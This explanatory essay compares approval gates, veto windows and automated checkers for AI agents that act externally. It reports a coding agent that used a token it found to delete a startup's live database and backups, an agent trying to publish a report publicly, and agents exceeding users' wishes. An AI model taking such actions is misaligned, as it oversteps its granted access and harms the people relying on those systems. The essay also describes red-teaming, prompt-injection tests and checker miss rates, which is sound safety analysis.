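# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI agents that act externally: what they mean and how to verify them

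## What an AI agent does and where a person can stand in the process

"Human in the loop" means that a person takes part in running an automated system. Engineers have used the phrase for decades about aircraft, weapons and machine-learning software. AI systems now send messages, move money, change records and publish code, and their makers and regulators often use the phrase as an assurance that a person stays involved while the machine does the work. What that person does varies widely. Some systems act only after a person approves, some go ahead unless a person objects in time, and some send a person a report after they have acted.

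### From a goal to an external effect

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using software tools. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and it produces text. In an agent, unlike in a chatbot, the surrounding software treats some of that text as instructions and executes them.

Suppose a company asks an agent to deal with last week's complaints about late deliveries. The model writes a plan to find the complaints, match each one to an order, work out what the company owes, and reply. It then produces a tool call, a single request to a piece of software, to search the complaints inbox. The software runs the search and returns the result to the model, which uses it to produce the next call. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing report instead of another call.

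Nobody can write out beforehand everything an agent will do, because each call depends on the result of the one before. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers cannot list all the possible sequences of actions because agents are designed to work without step-by-step instructions, which is why people want them, and that testing long sequences takes far more resources than testing single answers. Someone therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it runs. Checking the final output is not enough, partly because later steps may build on an earlier mistake, such as calling a real tool with the wrong settings or misreporting what a tool returned.

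Most calls in a run like this are harmless in themselves. When an agent saves a reply to a customer as a draft, it changes one item in a mailbox, and a supervisor can correct or delete the draft before the customer sees it. The next call sends the email, and the customer may soon act on it. Sending the email has an external effect, meaning a change that reaches people or systems beyond the agent's own workspace.

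An agent can upload a program to a private repository, which is online storage that only the company's developers can open. If the program contains a password by mistake, the developers can remove it from the code and change it at leisure. If the agent uploads the same files to a public repository, strangers can copy the password before anyone at the company notices, and deleting the upload does not remove their copies. The two uploads may be calls to the same tool with one setting changed, so a supervisor who knows only that "the agent uploaded the code" does not know whether the code was made public.

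A tool's name also doesn't always show whether using it has an external effect. Some companies configure their private repositories so that new code goes straight onto the live website, which means that uploading code there already has an external effect. Even looking something up can have an external effect, because a request to an outside web address carries whatever data the agent puts into it. Mitchell and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the harms from agents, along with silently deleted files and unauthorised financial transactions. To identify when an action takes external effect, one has to know what each tool call triggers in the systems connected to it.

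Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, similarly separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and distinguish a model's output from an agent's decision and its action. These distinctions help identify where a person stands in the process. Someone can set the goal and permissions before the run starts, read the plan, review a single call before the software executes it, watch the run, or read the log at the end of the day. All of these are ordinarily called involvement, but the person who reads the log is too late to stop a bad email, and the person who read the plan approved replying to customers without seeing the text of the replies.

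### In, on and over the loop

Writers on automation use three prepositions for these positions. A person is *in* the loop when the system cannot act without their contribution, and *on* the loop when the system acts by itself while they watch. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanwashing* that "on" usually indicates a human who could intervene but does not have to. *Over* the loop has the least settled meaning. It often refers to someone who sets goals and limits and reviews results in bulk, without following single actions, though some writers use it to mean the same as "on". Writers use all three terms loosely, and companies describe all three positions as "in the loop".

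The phrase "human in the loop" is loose partly because of its history. Mitchell and colleagues trace its current use for agents to three traditions that had different purposes.

In aviation, the concern was whether a pilot working alongside automatic controls understood the situation well enough to prevent an accident when the controls failed. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the concern was authority to use force. In 2012, Human Rights Watch classified such weapons by whether a human must initiate the weapon's action (in the loop), may abort it (on the loop) or plays no part (out of the loop). Machine-learning researchers used "human in the loop" to describe people who label examples or correct a model's answers so that it learns. This work improves models, but it happens during training and doesn't give anyone a way to stop a particular payment when an agent is about to make it.

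According to Mitchell and colleagues, an agent's user must both prevent unintended harm and authorise consequential actions, and the developer may also use the record of those interactions to train later models. A company can truthfully report human participation when people are involved only in training. Wilson and colleagues therefore advise anyone who encounters the phrase "human in the loop" to ask first whether it refers to training or to decisions a finished system makes.

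They identify a second confusion, between being informed and being in control, which matters more for agents. The early engineering loop was physical. In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan and colleagues at MIT studied undersea vehicles with mechanical arms. Information travelled from the vehicle's sensors to an operator, and instructions travelled back to its motors. In one experimental system, the operator could store a series of commands for taking a nut off a bolt and start it with a button. Another button stopped everything, and the arm then stayed still until the operator signalled again.

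In an office, a colleague who asks to be "kept in the loop" wants copies of the emails but isn't expected to act on them, so information normally flows only one way. Wilson and colleagues argue that decision-making software generally lacks the return path of a real control loop, and that the loop is therefore a poor metaphor for it.

For agents that conclusion seems too strong, because a tool call that waits for a person's approval does have a return path, and an engineer can check whether it exists. The underlying distinction between being informed and having control still holds up well. A supervisor who is notified of every refund is informed, while one who must click before the payment software will pay has control. A person can also have control without information. If an "Approve" button appears next to a message that omits the amount and the recipient, the person can stop the payment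 but has no basis for deciding whether to.

### What happens when the person does nothing

Older research on levels of automation contains a simpler test, which Wilson and colleagues put to designers as two questions: does the machine act unless someone stops it, or does it act only when someone tells it to? These two arrangements can look the same on a screen.

Under a **duty to approve**, the agent doesn't act until a person says yes, whereas under a **right to veto**, it goes ahead unless a person says no in time. If nobody responds, only the duty to approve prevents the action.

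The distinction is nearly fifty years old. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page review of the remote control of underwater vehicles, set out a scale of ten levels of automation. At the bottom, the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer for execution. At the top, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. The levels that concern agents most lie in the middle:

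- At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
- At level 6, the computer selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it.

At level 5 the human must approve an action before the computer takes it, while at level 6 the computer will act unless the human vetoes it. At level 7 the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did, so the human is informed but has no control over that action. The level 6 veto depends on the human having "plenty of time" to use it, and the scale doesn't specify how much time that is. When Sheridan restated the scale with two co-authors in 2000, level 6 gave the human only a restricted time to veto.

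An invented example shows how much the two levels differ. At noon, a retailer's AI agent finishes processing a batch of complaints and proposes 300 refunds of $40 each, $12,000 in all. Twenty of the refunds are mistakes. The supervisor has just left for an hour-long lunch.

If the supervisor has a duty to approve refunds, all 300 are still waiting at one o'clock. The company has so far lost nothing to the 20 mistakes, but 280 customers with good claims have waited an hour for their money. If the supervisor instead has a right to veto refunds within a ten-minute window, the agent pays all 300 at ten past twelve. The 280 customers are content, but $800 has gone to the wrong people. The supervisor was at lunch in both cases, and in both the company could tell its customers that a supervisor oversees every refund.

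Even if the supervisor had stayed, ten minutes for 300 refunds would allow only two seconds each, so a diligent person could do little more than skim the list for odd amounts. Requiring approval would remove that deadline. At thirty seconds a refund, however, the review would take two and a half hours, which tempts people to approve the whole batch with a single click. With a short list and an attentive supervisor, both arrangements can let the good refunds through and stop the bad ones, so a customer could not tell which arrangement they were buying from a sales demonstration with three refunds and a person at the keyboard.

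Whether a supervisor has a right to veto a payment or must approve it first depends on what the software does when no answer comes, not on the wording on the screen. If a request for approval counts as a yes after ten minutes, the supervisor has a right to veto, even if the button reads "Approve". If the request expires as a no, the payment needs the supervisor's approval. A company could also combine the two by starting the ten minutes only when the supervisor opens the list. Payments would then wait while the supervisor is absent, but go through if the supervisor opens the list and doesn't answer in time. The gate, the point in the software where an action waits for a person or a rule to release it, determines which of these happens. Whether an approval amounts to a real decision is a separate question, for which the law has its own tests.

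### "Involved": the Shenzhen talks

Public statements about human involvement, including those about the use of force, often omit the silence rule. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI, among other subjects, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans would have a part in military uses of AI.

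AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in more than one way. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then added in the same sentence that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

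These are different commitments. "Any military decisions" would include a routine order for spare parts, while "major" actions exclude minor ones, and Bessent did not say how to tell them apart. "Involved" is vaguer still, since it could describe an officer who must order the strike, one who may abort it, or perhaps one who only watches it on a screen. It is also unclear from all three wordings whether the strike would go ahead if that officer's communications failed.

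The written record has less detail than the interview. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, found a single line on the AI talks in China's official readout. It called for the two countries to cooperate on security risks and keep AI "always under human control", but did not mention military decisions. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and gave no details. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, the two governments had released no joint statement or treaty text on the AI understanding by 21 November, although the American, Chinese and Russian leaders did issue a joint statement on nuclear risks around the same meeting.

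The wording became stronger as the story spread. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) used "in charge" in the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* and "in the loop" in the summary, but also noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent's word, "involved", doesn't support either phrase taken strictly.

An earlier understanding between the two countries was narrower and more specific. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The most natural reading is that a human must approve that decision, though the statement does not describe the procedure either.

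## The case for approval before each consequential action

Most supporters of an approval requirement want a person to approve any action with a serious external effect before the agent takes it, but would let the agent do most of its other work alone. They therefore have to explain why the agent should ask first and how to decide when it must.

### Why ask first

Reviewers are sometimes away or miss notifications. When an agent needs approval before it acts, a missing response delays the action, and supporters think a delay is better than an unreviewed action. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends denying actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, written for customers of Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises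 passing an unanswered request to another reviewer or using a safe fallback, typically blocking the action.

A fault in an approval system is also easier to notice than one in a veto system. If requests for approval stop reaching the supervisor, payments stop too, and somebody complains. If notices offering a veto stop arriving, payments continue and the company may not find out for weeks.

Getting approval beforehand matters most when nobody can undo the action. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. While trying to fix something unrelated, the agent found an access token, a stored credential that works like a password, on the user's machine. It used the token to send Railway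 a single deletion command, which Railway's software carried out at once. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that the founder complained that one command could wipe the data and its backups without any confirmation. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage, in a summary marked as AI-generated.

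Nobody could have vetoed the deletion in nine seconds. A request for approval would at least have held it until someone looked at the request, but the reviewer would also have needed to understand it. The command identified its target only by a string of letters and digits, so a developer shown the raw text would have seen that the agent was about to delete a storage volume, but not that a business ran on it. Railway eventually recovered the data, but PocketOS couldn't count on that at the time and had already begun rebuilding what it could by hand.

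Approval can also protect people who never agreed to deal with an agent. Microsoft's *Reduce autonomous agentic AI system risk* points out that agents may affect people who did not start the interaction. LLVM, an open-source project that produces tools for building software, addresses this concern by banning agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, including review tools that publish comments by themselves. Contributors may still use any AI tool, provided that they read and review the output before asking anyone else to. LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that nuisance contributions made with language models had increased over 2025.

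The harm LLVM describes is modest but hard to reverse. A maintainer can quickly delete a worthless comment but can't recover the time spent working out that it was worthless. Requiring the sender's approval moves that work back to the person who chose to use the agent. But it doesn't give the recipient a say, and a careless sender can keep approving worthless comments. LLVM therefore also lets its maintainers demand a justification for a contribution, label it "extractive" and, if the contributor does not improve it, have the discussion locked.

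Supporters also value having a person who is accountable for each action. Under LLVM's policy, the contributor is always the author and is fully accountable for the work, whatever tool produced it. A company could assign responsibility without approvals by naming an owner for each agent, but approval links a named person to a particular payment or email that they had the chance to refuse. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* also notes that regulations may require human approval for certain actions.

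### Which actions need a yes

Most published schemes sort actions by some mix of three tests: whether someone can undo the action, how many people or systems it affects (which engineers often call its "blast radius"), and how bad the worst realistic outcome would be. The table applies these tests to five common actions.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Whom does it reach? | Realistic worst case | Reasonable treatment |
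|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | Nothing to undo | Nobody, unless the agent passes the contents on | The file holds a password | No approval, except for secrets |
| Editing a draft | Yes, if the software keeps the old version | Nobody outside | Someone loses an afternoon's work | No approval, or one quick yes |
| Emailing a customer | No | One customer, or a whole mailing list | A false promise, or another customer's data | Approval of the exact text and recipients |
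| Paying an invoice | Sometimes, if the recipient cooperates | The company and the payee | The full sum goes to a fraudster | Approval, with a second approver for large sums |
| Deleting a live database | Only with a working backup or a delay | Everyone who relies on the service | The business loses its records | The agent proposes and a person carries it out |

Providers agree more about the bottom of this table than the top. AWS recommends letting agents read freely, having one reviewer approve low-risk changes, and applying stricter approval to financial transactions, data deletion and external communications. Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points* is more permissive about drafts, because it lets an agent act alone when an action is easy to reverse and its effects stay local. For actions that are hard to reverse, it requires approval if the reach is small. If the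 reach is any wider, the agent may only suggest the action and a human must execute it. Similarly, Railway has a file-deletion command that will not run when an AI agent invokes it.

Even reading data can require approval. Microsoft advises explicit approval before an agent reads passwords and other secrets from the company's service for storing them. The PocketOS deletion supports that advice, since the agent could not have sent the command without first finding the token.

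Whether an action can be undone also depends on how engineers have built the system. When the agent deleted the PocketOS database, Railway already allowed 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through its website, but not one made through the programming interface the agent used. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), both routes now have the same 48 hours. This changes the case for prior approval, because the customer has two days to veto a deletion before the data is permanently lost. The service may still stop working in the meantime, which is a reason to ask before deleting a live database even when the data is recoverable.

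A list of action types will miss some dangerous patterns. For example, a single $40 refund is trivial, but 300 of them in ten minutes suggests that something has gone wrong. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions as well as for unusual behaviour, such as an agent choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also suggests letting users set limits, such as a price above which the agent must ask before buying. AWS's scheme factors in request frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies.

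An approval step can let the reviewer edit a request as well as approve or refuse it. If an agent proposes a refund of $400 when the customer is owed $40, a reviewer who can edit the request can correct the figure, while one who can only refuse has to send the agent back for another attempt, which may contain a different mistake. AWS describes a feature of its agent-building service that passes the proposed call to the AWS customer's own software, which can present it to a person, change its details or reject it. Google Cloud describes checkpoints where a person can approve a decision, correct an error or supply missing information. In its example, an agent removes identifying details from patient records, then waits for a compliance officer to check the dataset before release. IMDA thinks editing is especially useful for plans, and suggests that for high-risk actions, reviewers could be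 required to write down their reasons. An edit also shows that somebody read the request, which a click on "Approve" does not.

### Where heavy users still want to be asked

Some engineers who no longer approve routine commands still approve a few kinds of action themselves. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its "auto mode", a second AI system allows or blocks each action in place of a person. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses this mode for all his coding, often in three or four sessions at once, but makes an exception for work that affects other teams. When the agent reviews a colleague's pull request (a proposed change to shared code) on his behalf, he turns the approval prompts back on and checks each review before it goes out.

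Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, has similarly set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. He told Vorwerck that he doesn't like the agent acting for him when he is communicating with another person. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, sets his limit at production, the live systems that customers use. He checks every call there by hand because, in his words, "you're still responsible for what happens."

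Vorwerck wrote the article for Anthropic about satisfied customers, so it is weak evidence of how common these habits are or whether they prevent harm. It is still useful because these customers want some approval prompts despite having strong reasons to dislike them. Zhou and Magnussen want to be asked when an action reaches someone else, and Kunsman when a mistake could be catastrophic. The tests in the table would require approval in roughly the same cases.

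Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though it presents the automated checker as safer than a typical user clicking through prompts. In the company's experiment, human approvers missed most of the dangerous commands. The two positions are compatible if people pay more attention to rare requests about live systems than to frequent, routine prompts, but the experiment did not test that.

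### Is approval too slow?

Vorwerck objects that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. One of Zhou's agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the morning, none of which it would have finished if it had stopped at 10:05 to wait for permission to run a test.

The supporters' main reply is that this objection applies to approving every action, which they don't propose. Suppose an agent makes 400 tool calls a day and a careful reviewer needs a minute for each. Reviewing them all would take six hours and forty minutes. Before auto mode existed, Zhou built a prototype that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. At that rate, the reviewer would have 40 calls to check, which would take forty minutes.

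In an example from IMDA's framework, Dayos, a company that automates office work, scored each type of internal IT request on how severe an error would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix for another 30%, but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes changes to security settings.

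Waiting for approval need not hold up other work, either. Cloudflare describes software that can hold an action for months without keeping the agent running, send the reviewer a reminder after four hours and alert a manager after a day. Microsoft says that human control points don't reduce how often teams release software, but it offers no figures, and the claim is unlikely to hold for a team whose only approver is away.

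People may also think more carefully about each request when they are asked less often. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of single permission requests. This is consistent with people considering larger decisions carefully and approving small ones with little thought. It is weak evidence, though, because a plan gives people much more to disagree with, including matters of taste, and most single requests are probably harmless.

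None of these replies helps when the delay causes the harm. A bank that waits for approval before freezing a stolen card may lose money. Supporters of prior approval have to treat such cases as exceptions or accept the loss.

### Who decides what counts as consequential?

If most actions never reach a reviewer, the person who sorted them has arguably made the decision that matters. At Dayos, the agent handles "access requests" without an engineer but may not touch "permission modifications". Granting someone access usually modifies their permissions, so whoever words the two categories decides whether an engineer ever sees the request. Even if Dayos later withdraws the access, it cannot take back anything copied in the meantime.

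Supporters can concede much of this. AWS does so for standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern of action once and later matches go through without a new request. AWS says these approvals move human judgment "to at-grant time", when the reviewer approves the pattern. Supporters answer that a person still makes the judgment in writing, with time to think and in a form that colleagues can challenge. AWS would limit each standing approval to a specific command or resource, keep it revocable, and exclude high-risk actions or require fresh confirmation at intervals. Dayos also has a reviewer audit a sample of the automated cases every two weeks.

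The sorting can go wrong, and *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calls its accuracy critical. The paper's design limits the damage by applying rules in a fixed order. The software first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. An action that nobody foresaw therefore reaches a person, whereas a system that asks only about listed dangers would let it through. AWS adds that fixed rules should determine the final sorting. A language model that reads the same emails or web pages as the agent could be misled by text planted there to make a dangerous request look routine.

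These safeguards are weaker once users write their own rules. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to cover practically any command. AWS warns against such blanket permissions because they remove human oversight from a whole class of actions. Claude Code's auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Whether a person approves every consequential action, as promised, therefore depends on who can edit the list of exceptions and how long that list is.

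## The case for letting an agent act unless it is stopped

If users keep adding exceptions to an approval rule, one response is to let the agent act by default and focus on stopping what goes wrong. A person can watch the agent and veto actions as they come up. Alternatively, people can set limits in advance and have an automated checker, usually a second AI model, allow or block each action, so that nobody has to look until it blocks something. Supporters of both arrangements think human attention is scarce and routine approvals waste it. But a veto works only if the person is quick enough, and a checker works only if it correctly judges what the user wanted.

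### Management by exception

Aircraft designers faced a similar choice. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a set of NASA guidelines, distinguishes two ways of managing a highly automated flight. Under management by consent, the automation works towards goals the pilots have set but needs their consent before it begins a new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. Under **management by exception**, it does everything the flight requires unless a pilot objects.

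The Airbus A320 worked partly by consent, since it would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Otherwise, the flight management systems of the day could fly an entire mission from stored instructions unless the pilots changed the goals. Pilots did so fairly often, usually because air traffic control had revised the route during descent, so making exceptions was routine.

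Billings credited capable automation with gains in safety, reliability and productivity, but it could leave pilots with very little to do. Even good pilots get tired, lose concentration or worry about personal problems, and Billings expected them to resent and bypass any task that existed only to prove they were still in the cockpit. He therefore leaned towards consent, although he warned that it could become "perfunctory".

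A supervisor of AI agents is usually in a weaker position than those pilots. A pilot flies one aircraft and sits in front of its instruments, while an engineer such as Kai Zhou at Nuro may have four sessions running and check them when he needs to. An agent can also finish an action before anybody reads about it.

### The timing condition

A veto can prevent an external effect only if the person finishes three steps before the effect occurs. They have to notice the action, decide whether to stop it, and get the stop instruction to the software. Counting from the moment the agent issues the tool call, the condition is:

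*time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time to effect*

Suppose an email leaves one second after the agent calls the tool. A supervisor who happens to be looking at the screen might notice the call in two seconds, read the email in fifteen and click "Stop" in another two, for a total of 19 seconds. Reading faster would not help, because noticing the call already takes longer than sending the email. The supervisor therefore has no real veto over this email, though the button can still stop the agent's next one.

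Now suppose the software holds every email for ten minutes, or 600 seconds. The same supervisor finishes with 581 seconds to spare. Another supervisor is busy with other work and checks the held emails every fifteen minutes. They still need 17 seconds to decide and stop an email, so they must notice a bad one within 583 seconds of the call. If the agent is equally likely to write it at any point in the fifteen-minute cycle, the supervisor has a 583/900, or about 65%, chance of noticing it in time, so roughly one bad email in three goes out before they can stop it.

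Holding every email for sixteen minutes would give this supervisor time to stop the bad ones, but it would delay the rest too. An alert on the supervisor's phone would instead shorten the time to notice, at least until alerts became so frequent that the supervisor ignored them. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that a bad email is stopped, since a person who reads it in time may still think it harmless.

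The veto makes most sense when waiting does harm and the action is easy to reverse, as when an agent immediately freezes a bank card that may have been stolen. If the suspicious payments turn out to be the customer's own, staff can unfreeze the card.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Having time to stop an agent is useful only if someone is watching it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The study also measured how often users interrupted a turn, the period from when the agent starts working until it stops. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users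 interrupted around 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed instead that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The scepticism seems fair, since about 91% of experienced users' turns still ran without an interruption. The reasons people gave for interrupting, as classified by Claude, also have little to do with safety. The most common were that the agent needed missing context or corrections (32%) and that it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing harm is not among the top five, unless "excessive" covers it. The figures are decent evidence that experienced users steer the work, which requires some watching, but we can't tell from them whether those users would catch a dangerous command.

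These figures also don't isolate the effect of experience. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Because this count is per session, it doesn't contradict the per-turn result, but trust can also lead people to intervene less.

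Both short and long turns in the study make it harder to rely on a veto. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a watcher has less than a minute to stop anything the agent does in it. By early January, the longest one in a thousand turns had grown to over 45 minutes, long enough that a watcher may struggle to stay attentive.

Anthropic concludes that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that the test should be whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. Most supporters of prior approval could accept the first point, because they want approval only for consequential actions. A figure from Anthropic's study suggests that asking about irreversible actions need not be a great burden. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from customers' agents, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, which would mean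 about three approvals a day for an agent that makes 400 calls a day. The estimate is rough, because Claude classified each call in isolation and couldn't see what the customer's wider system did with it.

### A checker that answers before the action runs

An automated checker has no deadline to meet, because the software runs the action only after the checker has returned a decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described one such design in March 2026, and the company has since changed parts of it.

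When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code first applies any rules the user or an administrator has written to allow it, forbid it or require a person's approval. If no rule matches, most read-only actions go ahead, as do edits to project files, which developers can review and reverse with their usual tools. Nearly everything else goes to the checker, including internet requests and operating-system commands that change something.

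The checker reads the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple look-ups. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations because a plausible justification might sway the checker's decision. It also removes whatever the tools returned, because an attacker could have planted instructions in a file or web page. A separate scan looks for planted instructions before the agent reads the material. Without the explanations and tool results, the checker can miss relevant context. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the checker can't tell whether the agent found that ID by searching the company's systems or made it up.

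The checker works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it answers. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions Anthropic had collected in which the agent overstepped what its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine of the 52. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because the filter alone would have blocked about twenty times as many harmless actions.

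In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it sometimes treated a request like "clean up the PR" (pull request) as consent to a force push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

The default when the checker fails to answer matters as much as it does with a person. If the checker returns no verdict, for example because a request times out, Claude Code denies the action. The checker therefore takes the place of a human approver under a duty to approve. The user has less than a right to veto, because an action the checker allows runs immediately, leaving no time to object.

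### What it blocks, and when a person hears about it

By default, auto mode blocks the agent from deploying to live systems, mass-deleting cloud storage, granting new access permissions, merging code that no human has approved, and launching another agent that runs without human approval or isolation. The user can lift most of these blocks by naming the exact action, such as "force-push this branch"; a general request like "clean up the repo" is not enough. In a case Anthropic describes from its own offices, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

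Anthropic uses the term "hard denies" for prohibitions that no message from the user can lift. The built-in one covers sending code, secrets or other sensitive data to an outside destination. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denies in the settings file, but anyone who writes a new list and forgets to include the defaults removes the built-in prohibition. For actions that must never run, Anthropic advises administrators to put a separate deny rule in centrally managed settings. Claude Code applies that rule before it consults the checker, and developers cannot override it.

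After a block, the agent usually keeps working. It receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task, while the user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action. Auto mode pauses only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude Code then goes back to asking for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. A session could therefore have 19 blocks without pausing for a person, as long as no three came in a row.

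Some runs, such as a scheduled job at night, have no person to hand control back to. In the March design, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action still does not run, but the agent keeps working. The company therefore no longer gets the warning that a stopped run gave. An agent that keeps hitting blocks is either badly configured or attempting things it shouldn't, and the owner may not find out until morning.

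### From option to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described auto mode at its launch as a research preview that users had to switch on. On 14 August 2026 the mode became the default for new sessions on the company's individual and team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that day. In late October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Its documentation now gives auto mode as the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor. Sessions still start with manual approval in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and people who had already chosen a different mode keep it.

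The change matters most for people who never open the settings. In early August they approved each command that could change something, and by December they approved almost none, without choosing to make that change.

Anthropic had worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week red-team exercise, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Apollo inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had got past the checker. Anthropic strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tried attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, seen and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

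The result on unseen attacks is more informative because the combined figure includes attacks Anthropic had used to make its repairs. Anthropic also cautions that 7% is not the miss rate on real work, because Apollo built the attacks to find failures.

Another outside test offers only limited evidence about the checker, because the models resisted almost every attack by themselves and left it very little to catch. Trajectory Labs planted hostile instructions in material that agents would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But when Anthropic's latest models ran without the checker, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average.

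### Testing by someone other than the maker

Anthropic makes both the agent and the checker, and it benefits when customers leave the agent running. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This conflict of interest is a reason to be wary of Anthropic's conclusion that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. In its defence, Anthropic published the unflattering 17% figure and had Apollo test the checker on attacks it could not prepare for, although Anthropic reported Apollo's results itself.

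Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a group of university researchers, reported a less favourable result in November in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They tested three coding agents on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, each with an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code's checker blocked 11 of the 24 actions that went beyond those limits (46%) and 19 of the 52 that stayed within them (37%), a difference small enough to be chance. The checkers in OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions.

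The test was hard because most of the limits were unstated. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose files, and the answer key permits deleting only the user's own. Of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools returned, so a human approver who didn't already know the rule might well have allowed them too. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's checker missed only two of the 24, and its needless blocks fell from 42% to 2%. When they reran the tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action.

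This is good evidence for setting limits in advance, but doing so moves much of the work back to people, who have to know the limits and write them down. The researchers had an answer key to copy from. Real instructions will have gaps, and Yang and colleagues did not test incomplete ones. Using a stronger model as the checker did not make up for missing instructions. Claude Code's misses fell only because the stronger model refused to complete the second-stage review and the software counted each refusal as a block.

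Even when limits are clear, the checker also needs to see what an action will affect. When the researchers ran a common test procedure on several models, checkers given the rules but not the tool results missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations, compared with 4% when they also had the results. Anthropic withholds those results to keep planted instructions away from the checker, so this protection against attackers seems to make honest mistakes harder to catch.

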